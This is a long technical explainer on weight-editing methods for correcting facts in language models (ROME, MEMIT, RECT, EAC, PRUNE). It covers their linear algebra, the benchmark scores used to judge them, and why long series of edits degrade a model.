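# Null-space projection and condition-number constraints in lifelong knowledge editing of language models

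## What is a weight edit, and why do many edits in a row damage a model?

Knowledge editing means changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models reproduce many facts from their training text, and some of these are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is expensive. Some editing methods leave the model's weights alone and keep the corrections in an added module. Others use a weight edit, which is a change to a few of the model's weight matrices that makes it give the new answer without an added module.

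Much of the later work builds on two methods from the same group. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact at a time. Later that year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT. Both methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with baseball. Edits work in only one direction, so writing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" into a model does not write "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which needs a separate edit.

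A single edit usually does little visible harm. In sequential editing, the same model is edited repeatedly, with one edit or a batch of edits at a time. A long series is called lifelong editing. The model starts to lose other knowledge after somewhere between a few dozen and a few thousand edits, depending on the model and the editing method.

### The output matrix as a store of keys and values

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it in two steps. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a longer vector k, then the output matrix W turns k into v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Weight edits of the ROME family change W.

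Geva and colleagues observed in 2021 that feed-forward layers can act as memories, in which the neurons of the first matrix form a key and the second matrix retrieves a value. Meng and colleagues simplified this picture by treating the whole of W as a linear associative memory, an idea that Kohonen and Anderson published in 1972. The key is the input to W at a given token, the value is the output, and a fact is a key-value pair. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the wanted values are the columns of V, then W is chosen to make WK as close to V as possible in squared error.

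Each value is a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of the key, so all facts share the same numbers. Adding an update Δ to W changes the value of any key k by Δk, even if the edit was not meant to change the fact associated with k. A good edit makes Δk large for the new key and small for all the others.

### How ROME writes one fact

To choose where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran an experiment they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every hidden state. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the correct answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved state each time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability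 by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME as editing a layer fixed beforehand from averaged traces, rather than one picked for each fact. The default is layer 6 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The ROME paper used layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. It also tested edits at every combination of layer and token, and edits to the middle layers at the last subject token worked best.

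With the layer fixed, ROME computes the new key k\* by running the model on about twenty short random texts that each end with the subject's name, then averaging the inputs to W at the last token. Without the random texts, the overall score on ROME's benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Because the texts stop at the subject, the relation enters only through the value, although editing papers usually describe a key as encoding subject and relation together. Two edits about the same subject therefore get practically the same key.

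The method next uses gradient descent to find the target value v\*, a vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted for the layer's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "{subject} is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit changes its location to Paris. This step computes the vector that W should return, without changing any weights.

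What remains is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The authors assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds one term to this equation, ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtract the first equation from the second, write C for KKᵀ, and the update is

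Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the update away from directions in which the old keys are large and towards those in which they are small. The update is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

### From one fact to thousands: MEMIT

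An exact constraint suits a single fact. For a batch, Meng and colleagues gave up exactness and put old and new knowledge into one sum of squared errors. Let K1 and V1 hold the keys and wanted values of the new facts, and K0 and V0 those of the knowledge to be preserved. MEMIT minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K1 − V1‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖²

Since V0 is what W already returns for K0, the last term is just ‖ΔK0‖², the total change in the preserved values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

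Δ = RK1ᵀ(K0K0ᵀ + K1K1ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V1 − WK1

R is the residual, the gap between the target values for the new facts and the values W currently returns. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective that combines preservation and memorization. ROME imposes memorization as an equality constraint. MEMIT relaxes it to least squares, and this relaxation allows a closed-form solution for batches of edits.

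MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would express the new fact. Then it edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step it recomputes the keys, because an edit in one layer alters the inputs of the next. In one demonstration, MEMIT wrote the results of the November 2022 United States elections into GPT-J. The edited model passed the efficacy test on all of these facts and on 94% of the rephrased prompts.

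Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so K0 can't be built directly. The formulas need only the product K0K0ᵀ, which summarizes which directions the old keys occupy and how strongly. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, estimated this product by running randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 key vectors. They say every token of the text counts, including commas and words such as "the", not only subject words. Later papers sometimes describe the sample as facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 100,000 triplets of subject, relation and object. Because the preserved keys represent general text, a rare fact that no sampled article mentions has no key of its own among them.

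MEMIT multiplies the average of kkᵀ over this sample by a covariance weight μ (λ in the paper), typically 15,000. In effect, the preserved knowledge counts as 15,000 average keys, while each new fact counts as one. In the paper's experiments, raising μ better preserved unrelated facts and fluent text, but fewer edits took hold. The best compromise on GPT-J was near 10,000. Because MEMIT only weighs preservation against the new facts, a large enough batch of them can outweigh it.

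### The linear algebra on one small matrix

The constraints that people have added to these updates rest on a few terms from linear algebra, and a toy case with keys of length three is enough to explain them. Take two preserved keys, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), as the columns of K0:

| | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| entry 1 | 2 | 1 |
| entry 2 | 1 | 2 |
| entry 3 | 0 | 0 |

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, here 3 and 1. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, here 3. A matrix with a high κ stretches some directions much more than others, and a small error in its input can become a large relative error in its output.

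The product K0K0ᵀ is a three-by-three matrix. Its eigenvectors are the directions it rescales without turning, and its eigenvalues are the scale factors. Here the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0, and the first two are the squares of the singular values. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the third axis, along which neither key has a component. That axis is the null space of the preserved keys, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. If W has a single row, an update Δ = (0, 0, c) therefore leaves both preserved values unchanged, however large c is.

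Real keys rarely leave a direction completely empty. If we add a small third key, (0, 0, 0.1), the rank rises to 3, the zero eigenvalue becomes 0.01, and κ rises from 3 to 30. Strictly speaking, the null space is gone, so anyone who wants to use it must decide whether 0.01 is close enough to zero.

This toy case also shows what C⁻¹ does in ROME's formula. Suppose a new fact has the key (1, 1, 1) and its value should rise by 1. The smallest update that does this is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), but it shifts the values of the first two preserved keys by a full 1 each. ROME's formula gives roughly (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which shifts them by only 0.003. Nearly all of the change is on the third axis, where only the faint key lies, and that key's value moves by about 0.1. ROME's update interferes less but is longer, with a length of 1.00 against 0.58.

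### CounterFact, ZsRE and what the scores mean

Nearly all the evidence comes from two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. One record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football linebacker, to goaltender. It includes rephrased prompts about Snow, ten prompts about other players who are linebackers, and openings for the model to continue in free text. The statements are false so that the model gives them low probability before the edit, which makes a success more likely to be due to the edit. ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset by Levy and colleagues. Each record has a question with the answer to write into the model, a rephrased version of the question, and an unrelated question.

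Both datasets yield scores with the same three names, although the scores do not measure the same thing:

| Score | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | On the edited prompt, the new object is more probable than the old one | On the edited prompt, the new object is the top answer |
| Generalization | The same comparison on paraphrases | The same test on paraphrases |
| Specificity | For neighbouring subjects, the old (and for them correct) object is still more probable than the new one | The top answer to an unrelated question is correct |

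Papers that use CounterFact often also score the model's free text in two ways. Fluency measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences and drops when the model repeats itself. Consistency compares what the model writes about the subject with Wikipedia texts that fit the new object. Researchers test general ability separately, using tasks unrelated to the edits, such as summarization or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

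Efficacy on CounterFact is a weak measure because it checks only which of two objects the model rates as more probable, and a model that produces noise will get that right about half the time. Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J and measured 50.2 for efficacy, 50.4 for generalization and 50.2 for specificity. The harmonic mean of the three, a common summary score, was 50.3. Unedited GPT-J scores only 22.4 because it correctly rates the true objects as more probable, so the damaged model scores more than twice as high as the intact one. The ZsRE results reflect the damage better. After 10,000 ROME edits, the new answer was the most probable in 21.0% of cases, down from 26.4% before any editing, and specificity had fallen from 27.0 to 0.9.

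Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with MEND, a method in which an auxiliary network proposes the weight changes. CounterFact efficacy and generalization were both 50.80, specificity was 49.20, and all three ZsRE scores were zero. Efficacy and specificity add up to exactly 100, as one would expect if the model's preference between the two objects no longer depended on the prompt. This explanation is inferred from the scores, but a CounterFact score near 50 should probably count as a failure in any case. The stricter rule, under which an edit succeeds only if the new object is the model's top answer, avoids the problem.

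High efficacy can also mislead. In the same 10,000-edit comparison on GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 99.4, but the fluency score fell from 622 to 294, which "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" describes as complete generation failure. Meng and colleagues found ZsRE's specificity score insensitive because its unrelated questions can be about any subject, while damage is most likely on subjects close to the edited one. The score is also low before editing, at 24.2 for GPT-2 XL, so a score after editing means little without the earlier one.

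Some losses don't show up in any of these scores. When 15 volunteers compared texts from models with a single inserted fact, they judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency score had not shown this difference in fluency.

### Early evidence of damage

The MEMIT paper tested how many edits in a row ROME could handle. On GPT-J, ROME worked well for 10 edits but had begun to degrade at 32. MEMIT, which edited all 10,000 facts in one batch, had an efficacy of 98.9 and a specificity of 73.7, compared with a specificity of 83.5 for the unedited model.

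Editing in a single batch is much easier than editing in sequence. Within a batch, the formula balances all the new facts against each other. In a sequence, each update accounts for K0 and its own new keys, but MEMIT's original formula has no term for Kp, the keys of facts that earlier edits wrote. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time, specificity declined continuously, as it had with ROME. The model also forgot facts from earlier in the series, although ROME caused it to forget almost three times as many. MEMIT was also less vulnerable to the single destabilizing edits that can disable a ROME-edited model.

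All of these measurements concern facts. The broader survey of general ability is by Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, the paper that also proposed RECT, a constraint on the update. They tested four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN (Knowledge Neurons), which picks out individual neurons linked to a fact and alters their weights. The models were GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. The edits were random draws from ZsRE. Before and after editing, each model attempted eight unrelated tasks without worked examples:

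- grade-school mathematics (GSM8K)
- natural language inference (RTE)
- open-domain questions (Natural Questions)
- yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ)
- choosing a reply in a dialogue (MuTual)
- summarization (SAMSum)
- recognizing names (CoNLL03)
- sentiment (SST2)

The experiments tested KN and ROME, which edit one fact per operation, with series of single edits. Performance on the tasks fluctuated considerably from edit to edit and trended downward. In the most extreme case, a single KN edit changed less than 1% of the parameters but reduced performance on all selected tasks to nearly zero. MEND and MEMIT instead edited a batch of facts in one operation, and performance fell in most cases as the batch size increased. Applying several batches in sequence produced the same pattern.

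Gu and colleagues then measured how much editing changes the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 20% had changed by more than 72.8%. The summed absolute change grew about sevenfold, from about 9,100 to 63,200. Fifteen independent random updates of equal size would have increased it about fourfold, so either the updates partly point the same way or the later ones are larger. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing changes the weights too much and overfits the model to the edited facts, and that the overfitting accumulates.

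The survey gives good evidence that editing damages general ability, and that this is not limited to one editor. Its evidence about the cause is weaker. Weight change and damage both increase with the number of edits, but this correlation does not show that weight change causes the damage, and KN's collapse after a single edit cannot be due to accumulation. The weight statistics cover only one editor on one model, and stop at 15 edits.

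### Interference and growth

Under sequential editing, a model can lose knowledge it had from training, facts that earlier edits wrote, and general ability, even the ability to write coherent sentences. The first loss means that ΔK0 has grown too large, and the second means that ΔKp has. General ability has no list of keys, so researchers can only hope that a sample of ordinary text covers it.

One explanation for the losses is interference. The update that writes a new fact also acts on every stored key that overlaps with the new one, and these small shifts add up over a thousand edits. MEMIT penalizes interference but doesn't rule it out. To address this, Fang and colleagues' method, AlphaEdit, removes from each update the part that acts on the preserved keys.

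The other explanation is that the sum of all updates grows large relative to the original matrix, so the edited W has different properties from the matrix the rest of the network was trained with. RECT and PRUNE both address this growth. RECT discards the entries of an update that change least relative to the original weight, while PRUNE shrinks the large singular values of the accumulated update to keep the edited matrix's condition number down.

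The two explanations overlap because the shift in a value cannot exceed the largest singular value of Δ times the length of the key, so a small enough update is harmless in any direction. But a larger update can also do less harm than a smaller one. In the toy matrix example, the update that didn't harm the preserved keys was nearly twice as long as the one that did. A method that limits only size may therefore still allow harmful directions, and one that limits only direction may let the update grow. Gu and colleagues' weight statistics fit either explanation because they measure how much the matrix changed, not which keys the change acted on.

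## How does RECT limit each update?

RECT (RElative Change in weighT) trims an update after an editor has computed it. It works with ROME, MEMIT or any other editor that adds a matrix Δ to the weights W, and it does not change how the editor computes Δ. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage from editing to excessive weight change, and they assume that only part of each update encodes the new fact. RECT is their rule for selecting that part and discarding the rest.

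### The rule

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute Δ with the chosen editor.
2. Divide each entry of Δ by the original weight in the same position and drop the sign. This gives the relative change, δᵢⱼ = |Δᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|.
3. Keep the k% of entries with the largest δ at their full value, and set all the others to zero.
4. Add the trimmed update to W.

As a formula, the trimmed update Δ′ is

Δ′ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ if δᵢⱼ is in the top k%, and 0 otherwise

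The only setting to choose is k. Take a matrix with a single row and keep two entries out of three:

| | entry 1 | entry 2 | entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Update | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Relative change δ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trimmed update | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

For the key (1, 1, 1), the full update raises the value by 0.55 and the trimmed one by 0.35. RECT doesn't adjust the surviving entries to make up the missing 0.2, so the edited value falls short of its target.

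In this example, RECT dropped the second-largest entry, 0.2, and kept the smallest, 0.05, because it ranks each change by its size relative to the original weight. This favours changes to small weights, and almost any change to a weight very close to zero ranks at the top. Keeping the two largest entries by absolute size would have raised the value by 0.5.

It is hard to see why the original weight should matter, because the change in a value is Δk, which doesn't depend on W. Adding 0.2 to a weight of 2 moves the output as far as adding 0.2 to a weight of 0.1. One could defend the ratio by arguing that large weights contribute more to the model's existing behavior and should stay as they are, but Gu and colleagues don't make that argument. They treat δ as a rough indicator of how important an entry is to the new fact.

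### What the rule takes for granted

RECT can work as intended only if the entries with large relative changes carry the information an edit needs, and those with small relative changes harm the model without helping the edit.

Gu and colleagues averaged weight statistics for single ROME edits over 100 random facts. They found that 20% of the entries had a δ above 0.077 and only 10% had one above 0.171. They infer that the update may be quite sparse, with most of its entries minor.

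But dividing by W can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the entries of W and Δ were independent draws from normal distributions centred on zero, so the update wasn't sparse. Some weights would be close to zero, making their ratios very large, and the ratios would follow a Cauchy distribution, which has long tails. If 20% of the ratios exceeded 0.077, 10% would exceed 0.158, which is close to the measured 0.171. The skew in δ is therefore weak evidence that the new fact is stored in a few entries.

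Gu and colleagues suggest that entries with a low δ probably correspond to noise and outliers in the editing data. This is an odd description of a ROME update, which comes from one key and one target value. Each row of the update is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k\*, and the entries of a row together produce the change in one entry of the value. The gradient descent that finds the target value could well introduce errors, but an error in one entry of that value scales a whole row of the update, not the scattered single entries that RECT removes.

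RECT also uses no preserved keys, and Gu and colleagues prove no bound on how far the values of such keys can move. Trimming can reduce or increase that movement. In the example above, the full update would shift the value for the key (1, 0, 0) by 0.2, while the trimmed update leaves it unchanged. For the key (3, 0, −2), the full update changes nothing, since 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, but the trimmed update shifts the value by −0.6. ROME and MEMIT set the proportions within a row so that contributions roughly cancel for keys common in ordinary text. RECT can disrupt this cancellation because it removes entries without regard to those proportions.

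Trimming reduces the sum of the update's squared entries. For ROME's rank-one updates, this means that trimming cannot increase the largest shift the update can cause for any key of a given length. This limit applies to one update at a time, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that this kind of trimming does not change how fast the weights grow over a series of updates.

### What the experiments found

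Gu and colleagues applied RECT to ROME and MEMIT, using facts from ZsRE. They measured how well the edits worked on the same three models as in their survey of general ability. For comparison, they ran the same editors without trimming, with entries chosen at random, and with entries chosen by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing a matrix into its main directions.

| Variant | Entries of the update kept | Result for the edits |
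|---|---|---|
| Unregularized | All | The reference |
| RECT, top 40% | Largest relative change | Over 94% of efficacy and generalization retained, specificity improved |
| RECT, top 20% | Largest relative change | Loses information the edit needs |
| Random 40% | Chosen by chance | Worse than RECT at 40% |
| PCA 40% | Main directions of the update | Worse than RECT at 40%, and more computation |

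The 94% figure depends on how the paper defines a successful edit. The paper uses the same lenient comparison of two answers as CounterFact, and a value that falls short of its target can still pass. This may partly explain why removing 60% of an update's entries lowers its score so little.

The random baseline shows that δ is better than chance at finding useful entries. It doesn't show that dividing by the original weight helps, because entries with a large relative change also tend to have a large absolute change. Under the bell-curve assumption above, a random 40% of the entries holds 40% of the update's squared size on average, while the top 40% by relative change holds about 70% and the top 40% by absolute change about 87%. RECT would therefore beat random selection even if the original weights were irrelevant. The paper doesn't include the natural control of keeping the largest entries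 by absolute size. It also doesn't test shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, which would reduce its size without changing the proportions within a row.

Gu and colleagues tested RECT's effect on general ability only on GPT-2 XL. The model kept more of its other skills as they set more entries of the update to zero, which they describe as a trade-off between editing and performance on other tasks. Trimmed updates preserved more ability than untrimmed ones on most tasks, including summarization, open-domain questions and yes/no questions, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. The paper plots these results as curves without tabulating the scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

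Gu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits, though later comparisons tested it over thousands. Weight statistics from Gu and colleagues suggest why this could be difficult. With ROME and no trimming, the share of entries with a δ above 0.171 rose from 10.0% after one edit to 28.9% after five and 52.2% after fifteen. RECT selects entries separately for each update, so the total set of altered entries can keep growing.

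### Editing Anchor Compression

*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the RECT paper, applies selection at an earlier stage. Its method, EAC, selects entries of the target value v\* before the editor computes the update. Like RECT, EAC builds on ROME or MEMIT.

The RECT paper first measures the sum of the absolute values of the edited matrix's entries in GPT-2 XL over a series of ZsRE edits. By the end, this sum had grown by 317% under ROME and by 61% under MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27% in the layers checked. The comparison is suggestive, but a matrix can change considerably while this sum stays the same, so the 0.27% doesn't show that fine-tuning left the weights nearly unchanged.

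In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues plotted the edited layer's outputs for 200 prompts from one task, before and after editing. The two sets of points were largely separable. As they set more columns of the update to zero, the edited model's points moved back towards the original ones. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation between weight change and damage, although some movement is guaranteed because setting every column to zero removes the update entirely.

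EAC then works as follows for each fact:

1. Run part of the gradient descent that finds v\*. For GPT-2 XL this takes 10 of ROME's usual 20 steps.
2. Score each entry of v\* by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss at that entry. A high score means that the entry is large and that the loss is sensitive to it.
3. Keep the entries whose score, ignoring its sign, reaches a threshold γ. These are the "editing anchors". Set the other entries to zero.
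4. Use the remaining steps to retrain the anchors alone, so that they take over the work of the entries that are gone.

The retraining adds two penalties to ROME's loss L, a combination known as an elastic net:

L(z) + a Σ αᵢ|zᵢ| + b‖z‖²

Here z is the value being trained, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. The factor αᵢ is roughly one divided by the entry's score, so the penalty for being large is greater for entries that matter less to the new fact.

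Retraining addresses one weakness of RECT, which is that it leaves the value short of its target. Selecting in v\* has another advantage that Xu and colleagues don't discuss. Each entry of the value corresponds to a whole row of W, so EAC scales or removes entire rows instead of zeroing individual entries within them. This preserves the proportions within each row, and therefore the cancellation that protects common keys. For example, the row (0.2, 0.05, 0.3) has no effect on the key (3, 0, −2) at any scale.

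Xu and colleagues say that the third step leaves the unselected dimensions unmodified, but their formula sets those entries of v\* to zero. If W currently returns 0.4 in such an entry, a target of zero requires a change of −0.4. The corresponding row of W stays the same only if the formula sets the change in the value to zero, rather than the value itself.

Xu and colleagues chose γ separately for each model, editor and dataset, by making single edits on 50 random facts and checking how well they took. The scores from these trials show what the compression costs. On ZsRE, no score fell by more than about 3 points. On CounterFact the losses were somewhat larger (each cell gives the score without and then with EAC):

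| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100 → 98 | 42 → 38 | 96 → 96 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 90 → 80 | 22 → 18 | 100 → 100 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, ROME | 100 → 100 | 36 → 32 | 78 → 88 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, MEMIT | 100 → 100 | 38 → 32 | 95 → 98 |

Efficacy here uses the stricter rule that the new object must be the model's top answer. With 50 facts, a 4-point drop is only about two facts, but generalization fell in all four rows.

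In sequential editing the ranking reverses, and the compressed edits hold up better. Xu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-2 13B one fact at a time, then tested the final model on the whole series. With plain ROME or MEMIT, the model kept only part of the latest edits and forgot earlier ones, while EAC retained more. They also tested inference, open-domain question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis, and report that EAC preserved over 70% of general ability on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3. They don't say how many edits preceded that measurement, and performance still declined over long series of edits.

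In the ablations, removing the selection step reduced the model's general ability on open-domain questions more than removing the elastic net did, and the model did best with both. Xu and colleagues also compared their combined score with selecting entries at random, by gradient alone and by absolute size alone. The combined score gave the best editing performance on GPT-2 XL. The RECT experiments lacked this kind of size-only control. EAC changed editing time little. An edit to LLaMA-3 with ROME took 23.7 seconds with EAC and 27.5 without it, while an edit with MEMIT took 12.7 seconds with EAC and 11.7 without it.

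The main experiments compare EAC only with unconstrained ROME and MEMIT, so they don't show whether EAC does better than RECT. They also don't test a series of edits that each write a batch of facts, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation.

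## How does PRUNE restrain the condition number?

PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing) takes the total change that a series of edits has made to a matrix and shrinks it in the directions where it has grown largest. RECT, by contrast, trims each update separately, so it doesn't limit what the updates add up to. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRUNE, and four of its five authors also worked on RECT.

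### How the singular values grow

PRUNE builds on an experiment in which Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 7B with CounterFact facts, one at a time, and tracked the singular values of an edited matrix. If an editor changed several layers, they picked one at random. Under ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the largest singular value kept rising while the smallest barely moved, so their ratio, the condition number κ, also rose. In the plots of the 2025 conference version, κ stays under 200 over 200 ROME edits and under 600 over 180 MEMIT edits.

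If the smallest singular value stays constant, κ is proportional to the largest one. These measurements therefore can't show whether a high κ causes the damage or whether any very large update would.

Ma and colleagues also measured the largest singular value of the summed update alone:

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
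| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

Ma and colleagues explain the growth by repetition. Suppose someone makes the same edit N times, changing the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" to "Biden". If every edit adds the same matrix, the largest singular value of the sum is N times that of one update. Real edits differ but share some information, and they call the excess "editing overfitting".

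The example doesn't quite match how ROME and MEMIT work. They scale each update by the gap between the target value and the value the matrix currently returns. The first "Biden" edit already closed that gap, so the second should add little.

Repetition also can't explain the last column of the table. Two hundred equal updates that all point the same way would give twice the largest singular value of one hundred, but MEMIT's value grew fortyfold. The largest singular value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the largest singular values, so those of MEMIT's second hundred updates must have averaged at least 9.1. The first ten updates together reached only 7.46, so later updates must have been much larger than early ones.

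One possible reason is feedback. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses ROME's update in a simplified form that leaves out the statistics of the preserved keys (C is the identity matrix). Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W. Substituting the simplified update then gives

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old is the value the matrix returned before the nth edit and v_new is the target. The matrix grows whenever the target is longer than the current value. A larger matrix returns longer values, and if the next target is again longer by a similar proportion, the growth compounds. The paper concludes that the expected squared norm grows exponentially with the number of edits.

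*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* instead derives an upper bound linear in the number of edits for editors that ignore earlier edits, as the original ROME and MEMIT do. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the linear bound assumes that the residual never exceeds a fixed length, and the feedback would break that assumption.

A single bad edit could also cause a jump. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) shows a typical series of edits on GPT-J in which one "disabling edit" by the original ROME code produced a huge update and an immediate loss of general ability. With a corrected implementation, updates were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly. A disabling edit might explain ROME's rise from 15.62 to 57.61, but it is a less natural explanation for MEMIT. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the jumps came from single edits.

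Similar growth appears on a newer model, Llama3-8B. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) plots the norms of the model's edited matrices after 5,000 and 10,000 edits. The norms rose with every edit, reaching more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and about twice under AlphaEdit, while those in unedited layers did not change. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that both the norm and κ rise substantially on the same model under ROME and MEMIT. RECT and AlphaEdit slowed the rise, but it was still noticeable after many edits.

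### The algorithm

PRUNE relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that says how strongly the matrix maps one onto the other. The method has five steps:

1. Run the series of edits with any editor, and compute the summed update. This is the edited matrix minus the original W, so a saved copy of W is enough.
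2. Decompose W and the summed update separately.
3. Take the largest singular value of W, σmax, as the threshold. Leave every piece of the summed update with a singular value at or below σmax as it is.
4. Replace each larger singular value σ̂ with F(σ̂) = log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σmax) + σmax.
5. Rebuild the summed update from the same directions with the new singular values, and add it to W.

Suppose σmax is 10 and the logarithm is natural. PRUNE then reduces MEMIT's 935 to 6.84 − 2.30 + 10, or about 14.5. It reduces the 23.39 reached after 100 edits to 10.8 and leaves the 7.46 after 10 edits unchanged. PRUNE therefore has no effect at the start of a series of edits and a stronger effect as the update grows.

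A smaller base α compresses less. With a base of 1.2, the same 935 becomes 34.9. Ma and colleagues used values between 1.2 and e (about 2.72), depending on the editor, model and dataset, and they don't explain how they chose them.

Just above the threshold, the formula shrinks a singular value only if σmax is larger than 1/ln α, which is 1 for the natural logarithm and about 5.5 for a base of 1.2. For example, if σmax were 2 and α were 1.2, a singular value of 3 would grow to 4.2, though very large values would still shrink.

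PRUNE controls κ well at the upper end, where it limits the largest singular value. The largest singular value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the largest singular values, so the edited matrix in the first example has a largest singular value of at most 24.5 with PRUNE, compared with at least 925 without it.

PRUNE places no such limit on the smallest singular value. Suppose W has singular values 10 and 5, and an update subtracts 4.9 along the direction of the 5. The update's only singular value, 4.9, is below the threshold, so PRUNE does not change it. But the smallest singular value of the edited matrix falls to 0.1, and κ rises from 2 to 100. PRUNE therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on κ and relies on the observation that the smallest singular value hardly changes in practice. An update can also grow in many directions at once without exceeding the threshold in any of them.

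### Why PRUNE doesn't clip the edited matrix itself

A more direct way to lower κ would be to decompose the edited matrix and shrink its large singular values. Ma and colleagues reject this because it would inevitably damage the original W. A matrix with two rows shows how. Suppose W multiplies the first entry of a key by 10 and the second by 5, and that a series of edits adds 30 times the second entry to the first entry of the value. The two methods, both with a natural logarithm and a threshold of 10, give:

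| Matrix | First row | Second row | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original W | 10, 0 | 0, 5 | 2 |
| W plus the summed update | 10, 30 | 0, 5 | 20.5 |
| With PRUNE | 10, 11.1 | 0, 5 | 4.8 |
| Shrinking the edited matrix directly | 3.6, 10.4 | −1.0, 2.1 | 7.1 |

For the preserved key (1, 0), W returns the value (10, 0). Neither the edits nor PRUNE changes this value. Shrinking the edited matrix instead changes it to (3.6, −1.0), because the largest piece of that matrix mixes old and new content, and both shrink together.

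The example also shows that PRUNE can weaken the edits themselves. They were meant to add 30 to the first entry of the value for the key (0, 1), but after PRUNE they add only 11.1. Like RECT, PRUNE doesn't adjust the rest of the update to make up the difference. Ma and colleagues accept this loss because they believe that the largest singular values often hold redundant information from overfitting. That may be true for a series of overlapping edits, but the large singular value in the example accounted for the whole edit.

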